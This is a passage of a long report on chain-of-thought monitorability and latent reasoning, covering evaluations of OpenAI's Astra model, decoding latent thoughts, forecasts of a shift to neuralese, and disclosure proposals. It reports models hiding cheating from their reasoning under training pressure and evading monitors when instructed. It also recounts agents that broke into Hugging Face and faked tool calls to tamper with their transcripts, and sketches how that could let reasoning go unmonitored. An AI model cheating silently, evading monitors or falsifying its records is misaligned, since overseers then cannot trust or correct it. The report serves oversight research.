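OpenAI found that most leading models are fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and a monitor that read the chain did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and answers. The weakest results came from a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

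The study also compared models of different sizes, whose training compute varied a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasons at length can often replace a larger one that reasons briefly, with slightly lower accuracy and much better monitorability. OpenAI calls the drawback of this swap a *monitorability tax*. The larger model is probably harder to monitor because it does more work per token, so less of its reasoning has to appear in the text. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

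Two long reinforcement learning runs did little harm to monitorability, and the early steps improved it. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. Most of the new information was in the reasoning the model wrote before replying.

### Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

Nine months later, OpenAI ran the same suite on Astra, with a few additions. It gave the monitor three levels of access:

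| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and answers only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row comes from Astra writing less. This is an example of the first premise, that a model needing less text leaves less to read. At the same reasoning setting, Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, several of the gaps largely closed among the long chains.

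Even in long chains, gaps remained in two tests, one of destructive actions and one called Patient Opinion, which adds a patient's own view to a medical question. The added opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. No single chain contained an obvious falsehood, and the influence showed up only in statistics over many runs.

Astra's final answers, however, mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's. This is a real gain in the second row of the table, but some of the other gains there are artefacts, because the monitor had misjudged Sol's runs. The better actions and answers didn't make up for the poorer reasoning, since a monitor that saw everything still did worse overall.

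OpenAI also measured *CoT controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as using only lowercase letters. These instructions are harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so for other purposes. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, though OpenAI thinks this risk is largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning.

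These results make it harder to assess OpenAI's evidence that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A less monitorable model would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. The monitor also saw the models' actions, and it could detect many serious ones, such as deleting data, without reading the reasoning. The improvement is therefore probably real to some extent, but the number of flags isn't enough to determine how much.

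### What training does to monitorability

In November 2026, OpenAI followed up with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of where these changes come from. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues examined two proxies for monitorability, controllability and how much a model can do without a chain of thought. They found that ability without a chain of thought improves with some changes of architecture and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can raise controllability. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

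Both proxies measure what a model could do, but a model that can reason silently may still write out all its reasoning. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect for this purpose. For Astra, however, they changed in the same direction as the direct measurements.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to solve problems without a written chain of thought. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so if the relationship is causal, even an ordinary transformer that passes only tokens between steps will gradually become harder to monitor as it improves. Keeping the discrete bottleneck would slow this but not prevent it.

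In March 2026, OpenAI tested the controllability of 13 reasoning models and got scores between 0.1% and 15.4%. Larger models scored higher, but longer reasoning and further training after pretraining lowered the scores. Astra's controllability instead rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause the increase, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text. It is still looking for the cause.

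*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater intelligence can't fully explain the fall in monitorability, because the fall was larger than expected from earlier trends. One of its hypotheses is that newer training data contain many descriptions of companies reading their models' reasoning. No one has tested this yet.

The effect of breaking Pachocki's condition is better documented. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought. The share of the model's cheating that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Signs of cheating in the solutions also rose by 26%, so silent cheating may have become about four times as common. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which supports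 Google's conclusion that the pressure taught the model to stop mentioning its cheating.

Training can also work in the other direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output. The measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output:

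I(chain; output) = H(output) − H(output | chain)

If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, its answer carries one bit of information. If a reader of the chain can predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the chain supplied 0.53 bits. The reward needs no monitor and no labelled examples of misbehaviour, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

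They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, one of them through compression of its chain of thought. Monitorability improved in all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, monitors also got better at predicting unsafe responses. The reward encourages text that is sufficient for predicting the output, which is useful, but it does not guarantee that the text is faithful, because a made-up justification can predict an answer as well as the real reason can.

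AISI, which tests leading models before release, sees the same overall trend as OpenAI. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected in May.

### Decoding Coconut and CODI

Text thus reveals less about a model's reasoning than the simple argument suggests, and latent reasoning, at least in today's small models, is less opaque than its critics feared. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with the Coconut and CODI methods. Before decoding any of the six latent thoughts, they tested whether the models needed them by stopping the chain after zero to five thoughts and comparing the answer with the one the full chain gave.

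On ProntoQA and ProsQA, the latent-reasoning models rarely needed any of their thoughts, while models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps. The latent result agrees with the earlier tests of Coconut. Even when each model learned all three ways of answering (directly, in writing and through latent thoughts) from the same data, Coconut did no better with its latent thoughts than without them, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points, so there would be little point in monitoring such thoughts.

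On arithmetic, by contrast, every model needed at least some of its latent thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each thought through the model's output layer and listed the ten tokens it most resembled. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. One thought had 30 near the top of its list, a later one had 40, and the last had 70, the correct total.

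A search program then worked backwards from the answer to check whether all the numbers of a correct solution appeared in a possible order. It found a complete solution for up to 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right. So a latent model often follows the expected steps, in a form that a simple tool can read.

An overseer usually doesn't have the correct solution to look for in a model's latent thoughts, so the researchers developed a second method. It uses the contents of a thought to propose a reasoning step, then checks that step by changing the question. If a thought encodes 10 × 3, for example, changing the 10 to 12 should change its result from 30 to 36. The method produced a verified solution for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones.

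Latent reasoning tends to be harder to decode when the model makes a mistake, which is inconvenient because oversight matters most when something has gone wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that a failure to decode can serve as a warning. This may work for arithmetic errors, but it is less clear that it would work for a model that competently carries out a bad plan, since the individual steps might decode well.

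Both methods also learn from written solutions, which favours vectors that resemble written steps. Training a latent model only by rewarding its answers would not favour this resemblance. The steps here are also short equations, at most eight per solution, while a monitor of real agents has to recognise things like an intention or a belief about being tested.

### Text and latents under the same test

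*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares monitoring of text and latent reasoning most directly. It gives models questions with a biasing cue, such as a leaked answer or the user's opinion, and tests whether monitors can detect when a model relied on the cue. Some of the models reason in text, and others reason in latent thoughts that were supervised more or less strongly during training. A monitor can examine the latent thoughts by training a simple classifier on the hidden states, which is called *probing*, or by translating the thoughts back into words.

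Whether the reasoning was explicit or latent mattered less for monitoring than how much access the monitor had to the model's internals and whether the task's correct answer constrains the reasoning that can support it. In a maths problem, few calculations lead to a given number, so a model that starts from a leaked answer has to distort a step to reach it. But a fluent argument can support almost any answer to a question of opinion or general knowledge.

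Giving up text could still make reasoning harder to monitor. Relying on a leaked answer takes little computation, and Dhoot's results show that a model doesn't need to write down its reasoning in such cases. Text may do no better than latents here because it provides little evidence of this kind of misbehaviour to begin with. A test in which the misbehaviour itself takes many steps would be a fairer test of text's value for monitoring.

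Text is also easier to monitor in practice because it requires less access to the model. Anyone who receives a chain of thought can read it, including an outside auditor, while probing requires the model's hidden states and usually labelled examples of the behaviour being monitored. A probe trained to detect reliance on hints won't detect a different problem that nobody labelled.

### Translating activations into words

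*Natural language autoencoders* are meant to remove that last limitation. Like the autoencoders described earlier, they compress something and then rebuild it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. One language model receives a hidden state h from the model under study and writes a short description of it. A second one reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the hidden state, as ĥ. Training reduces the error

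‖h − ĥ‖²

which is small only if the description contains the information needed to rebuild the vector. Nobody has to say in advance what to look for. If the hidden state contains a suspicion that the task is a test, mentioning the suspicion should make the reconstruction better.

The method places a discrete token bottleneck outside the model. The model can still compute with full vectors, but the overseer has only a description in words. A description of 100 tokens can carry at most about 1,660 bits, while Kuratov and colleagues stored about 4,870 usable bits in a single vector. The description may therefore have to omit some of what a hidden state holds, and the omitted part could be important.

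The two translating models are also a sender and a receiver, like the agents in signalling games, and are rewarded for successful reconstruction. They could in principle converge on wording that allows reconstruction but misleads people. Starting from models already trained on English and penalising unnatural text both make this less likely, but a fluent description can still contain invented details. Wei and colleagues decoded solutions that read well but had no effect on the answers, which shows why any translation should be tested by changing the vector and observing what the model does.

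Coverage is also a problem because each description covers only one hidden state, and a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 of them. A monitor has to either choose a few states to describe or generate a great many descriptions.

Anthropic already builds some of its working monitors on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. But Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

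## Will latent reasoning replace token reasoning?

Until tools that translate hidden states become more reliable, oversight depends on how much of its reasoning a model still writes down. Text may stay primary, so that a model must write out any long piece of reasoning, as ordinary transformers do. Models may instead reason in both text and hidden states, as the full-bandwidth transformer does. Or they may reason in vectors, as Coconut does, and write only what they need to tell people.

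### Where to draw the line

In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Fabien Roger proposed a way to settle bets on this question. A model primarily uses text if it spends at least a million serial operations on its answer, so that it is thinking at length, and if every path of more than 100,000 of those operations passes through text. Text here means symbols that mostly stand for words or pieces of words and make sense to some human reader, but it doesn't have to reflect the model's reasoning faithfully. Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count, and a classic transformer has four per layer.

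The table applies that count to designs from earlier in the report.

| Design | Longest path that avoids words (heavy operations) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, one pass | 400 |
| Huginn with 32 loops | 530 |
| GPT-3 with six Coconut-style thoughts | 2,800 |
| 24-layer full-bandwidth transformer, 200-token answer | 19,000 |
| The same, 2,000-token answer | 192,000 |

Looping stays far short of Roger's limit, while the full-bandwidth transformer crosses it after about 1,040 tokens. But that model did nearly as well with its feedback switched off, so crossing the limit doesn't mean that most of the reasoning is hidden.

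Arike (2025), in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, considers a limit of 100,000 heavy operations too generous and sets it at 10,000 instead. Qwen3-235B, the deepest open transformer released that year as far as Arike knew, has 94 layers and needs about 470 such operations per pass, so under the higher limit a model could be 200 times deeper and still count as using text.

Geoffrey Irving objects that a depth limit rules out little unless it is very low, and this applies to both numbers. In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, also by Arike, Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He compares it to a company's assurance that it monitors the chain of thought, when the company gives no error rates.

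Arike finds this plausible, partly because OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 tampered with their own transcripts by faking tool calls. An agent that can do this only has to work out how to fake a call in one pass, rather than plan a whole escape. It can then do the rest of its reasoning unmonitored. Arike guesses that twice GPT-4's depth would not be enough to devise a robust way of doing this, but that 10 or 20 times might be. If GPT-4 is about as deep as Qwen3-235B, 10 to 20 times its depth is 4,700 to 9,400 heavy operations, which is below even Arike's limit.

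The same post cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its success at evading monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents pursue a hidden side task. Nobody has checked either guess by experiment, but a threshold that works for a bet about architecture could be far too loose for safety.

### The case for a shift

Arike lists seven arguments against a shift to neuralese and six for it, one of which is bandwidth. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, also relies on the bandwidth argument, in a passage that *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces. Arike adds, paraphrasing the researcher Eric Drexler, that it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use vectors turned out to be made of symbols for mouth noises. That would be strange,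 but the measured gains from passing vectors are small so far.

Shorter reasoning would save money more directly. Coconut and the models with abstract tokens needed far fewer steps, mostly on short problems, but the full-bandwidth transformer's answers were hardly any shorter.

The argument for latent reasoning that could strengthen the most concerns reinforcement learning. Ordinary transformers owe much of their lead in pretraining to parallel teacher forcing, but in reinforcement learning every model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, so a recurrent model is at less of a disadvantage. Arike reports that companies until recently spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later training, whereas the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply equal amounts.

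Suppose feedback increases pretraining compute by half, as in the larger full-bandwidth run, and leaves reinforcement learning compute unchanged. At the old 100-to-1 ratio of pretraining to reinforcement learning compute, the total rises by about 50%. If the two use equal compute, it rises by 25%, and if reinforcement learning uses ten times as much as pretraining, by less than 5%. The assumption that reinforcement learning needs no extra compute favors the recurrent model, since one of Cai and colleagues' two shortcuts for that stage failed. Still, this is the one economic argument for recurrence that gets stronger without any new invention, because the relative overhead shrinks as reinforcement learning's share of compute grows.

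Arike also argues that neuralese is strictly more powerful in the limit, because a model with hidden recurrence can still write a chain of thought whenever that works better. This argument is about what the model could compute, which training may never teach it to do, just as the deeper Coconut models failed to learn the search.

### The case for staying with text

Arike reports James Chua's view that natural language is a strong local optimum, a design that small changes tend to make worse. Pretraining data contain reasoning written in words, and there is no comparable collection of continuous thoughts to learn from. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code. If a model's concepts are far from human ones, it has to translate them into words, and if they are close, it gains less from reasoning without words.

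Recurrence requires more time as well as more compute. According to Arike, training runs rarely last more than six months, and each update has to wait for the previous one. A model that needs three sequential passes per batch instead of one can fit in only about a third as many updates. Larger batches compensate up to a point, after which returns diminish sharply.

Developers and customers also read visible reasoning to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to detect misuse. One reply to Arike's post quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one task because it made writing effective prompts much easier, not because it was smarter. Another reply says that capabilities researchers need to read the chain of thought to diagnose a model's weaknesses and design training that fixes them, and that this is one of the stronger reasons to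 expect no switch to latent reasoning. I find this more convincing than the appeals to safety, because a company that gave up readable text would lose these benefits itself.

Agents have another reason to keep using text, because their tools take written commands and return written results. By Redwood Research's definition, summaries of earlier work, stored notes and messages to other agents don't add to a model's opaque serial depth as long as they are text. But memory may not stay in text. A commenter on Arike's post expects future models to learn on the job through unreadable changes to their parameters, which would link many short hidden computations into a long one. Arike doubts that this would be dangerous in the same way, because a model with shallow passes would still have to write out any long plan it hadn't found ready-made. Redwood Research would count the whole chain of opaque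 memories toward opaque serial depth.

### How the forecasts have fared

The bluntest forecast was that neuralese would keep failing. In a discussion of *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, one sceptic calls it an obvious idea that no one seems to have got convincing results from. Arike argued similarly in 2025, noting that no such model worked at scale. Small changes to the transformer had failed, so Arike inferred that a successful design would have to be drastically different.

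That inference now looks weak, because modest changes to the usual design produced useful results in both Ouro and the full-bandwidth transformer. The sceptics are still right that nobody has shown that feedback between tokens works in a large model.

Most of the dated forecasts haven't come due:

- *AI 2027* has its fictional leading company adopt neuralese in March 2027.
- A prediction market mentioned in the replies to Arike's post gave October 11, 2027 as the expected date for the first public release of a model with neuralese recurrence.
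- Roger's market stood at 47% in 2025, when Arike cited it, for the proposition that early transformative AIs will primarily use text. It concerns the first announced system that can speed up AI progress thirtyfold, which no developer has yet announced.
- Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* put the chance at 70% by the end of 2030, for a leading model with millions of users.

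The last two figures are less similar than they look. Manifold's question would probably resolve as "yes" if further training made a model's English chain of thought unintelligible, or if a model thought in a mixture of text, images and video. Neither case requires the model to pass vectors between steps. The market is also thinly traded.

Another prediction market cited by Arike gave a 91% chance that transformers would still be the best language models by 2026. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, they were. This is weak evidence against neuralese, though, because looped and full-bandwidth models are transformers too.

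Forecasters did worse at predicting how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. By September 2026, Astra had apparently passed the no-CoT time horizon that *Think Fast* forecast for 2028. In a January 2026 issue brief (also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expected that leading models would remain unable to reason at length without a chain of thought in the near future. This is probably still true for long tasks, but the range of tasks that models can do without one has grown much faster than expected.

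Other companies are moving in the same direction, though less visibly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) covers developments through October and reports that no frontier model has been confirmed to use latent reasoning. It also quotes Google DeepMind's statement that Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than the company's past models, although its reasoning remains legible. Among open models, Redwood Research points to Kimi-K3, whose unusual attention layers give it much more opaque depth per layer than standard transformers, and calls this somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but Redwood Research attributes this to a flaw in its own measure, which counts long chains of operations that take very little compute.

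Over the next few years, models will probably do more hidden computation between words while still writing out their reasoning. Looping twice keeps the text, and in some comparisons at equal compute its gains already justify the extra computation. Models could also start carrying vectors between tokens if reinforcement learning keeps growing and the gains hold up in large models. The evidence is weakest for text becoming incidental, because methods that reason without it still do worse than written reasoning on most hard problems, and nobody has published a large model that works this way.

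### Why a developer might switch anyway

A developer that adopts a less readable design gets the full gain in performance but bears only part of the harm from weaker oversight. Suppose two companies can each gain 3 units by switching, but every switch makes both lose 2 units because AI in general becomes harder to control. Each company gains 1 unit overall by switching, whatever its rival does. But if both switch, each gains 3 and loses 4, so both are worse off than if neither had switched. People outside the companies also bear some of the loss and may get little of the gain.

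*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (Kahn, 2026) describes safety experts' fear that Astra could hasten the day when people can no longer monitor how agents reason. Ryan Greenblatt and several others feared that Astra would start a race towards deeper loops. Pachocki replied that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability", which he thought confused reporting might start.

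In the discussion of Arike's post, one commenter predicts that every AI company will adopt neuralese if it makes models meaningfully more capable, once the immediate problems with behaviour are fixed, and Arike agrees. Another argues that companies must refuse even if their models end up meaningfully less capable. This commenter puts the chance of failing to align advanced AI at 40% to 60%, rising to 60% to 80% without readable reasoning. These are personal estimates with little evidence that others could check, but someone who accepted them would give up a good deal of performance to keep reasoning in text.

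The dilemma disappears if the private gain is small enough. In the example, a company that lost more than 1 unit through harder debugging would have no reason to switch, whatever its rival did. Whether the dilemma arises in practice therefore depends largely on how much commercial-scale models would gain from hidden state, which outsiders can't measure.

### What developers have promised

The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability methods give similar insight. Its example is turning down a change that would slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much less legible. This case is easy because the improvement is small, and the brief doesn't say what to do about a large one. It also allows other considerations to override its recommendations.

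OpenAI's position is similar. Pachocki calls strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of the company's research, and OpenAI said it would deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. But Arike found an OpenAI job advertisement that mentions preparing for potential losses of monitorability. Neither the brief nor any of these statements sets a maximum hidden depth or a minimum monitorability score, so it would be hard to show that a developer had broken its word.

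### Proposals for disclosure

Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things in the system cards they already publish:

1. whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and the relevant details of the architecture;
2. how easily a person can follow the text;
3. how well the text matches the model's actual computation;
4. what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system;
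5. how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

They chose these from 21 candidates, then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each of the five had been reported by at least one company, so the list is feasible. However, the companies mostly rely on their own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of test open to allow for better methods and make gaming harder, but this means two companies' scores may not be comparable.

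Disclosure could ease the competitive problem by assuring each company that its rivals are also keeping their models readable. It could also embarrass companies whose models become less readable. Davies and Bearman concede that embarrassment may not be enough, since OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability, drew much criticism and released the model anyway.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) aims to catch such changes earlier. It asks companies for independently verified figures on the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months before. This includes internal prototypes, because a company can abandon an architecture more easily before it has built a product on it. The verifiers wouldn't need to see the design. Interviews with employees, plus a way for employees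 to report false statements, could be enough, and a company could give its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. For Astra, such a multiple would be more informative than Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, whose depth is unpublished.

Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and to let outside experts test whether its models can be trained to hide their reasoning. Depth figures alone would not reveal some risks. For example, agents that share parts of their key-value caches could communicate in vectors while adding little depth.

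Both proposals are voluntary, but European rules may make some reporting harder to avoid. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, have to report this to the European Commission's AI Office. They would therefore have to tell the office about a drop in monitorability like Astra's, even if they didn't tell the public. This duty to report would not require them to build more readable models.
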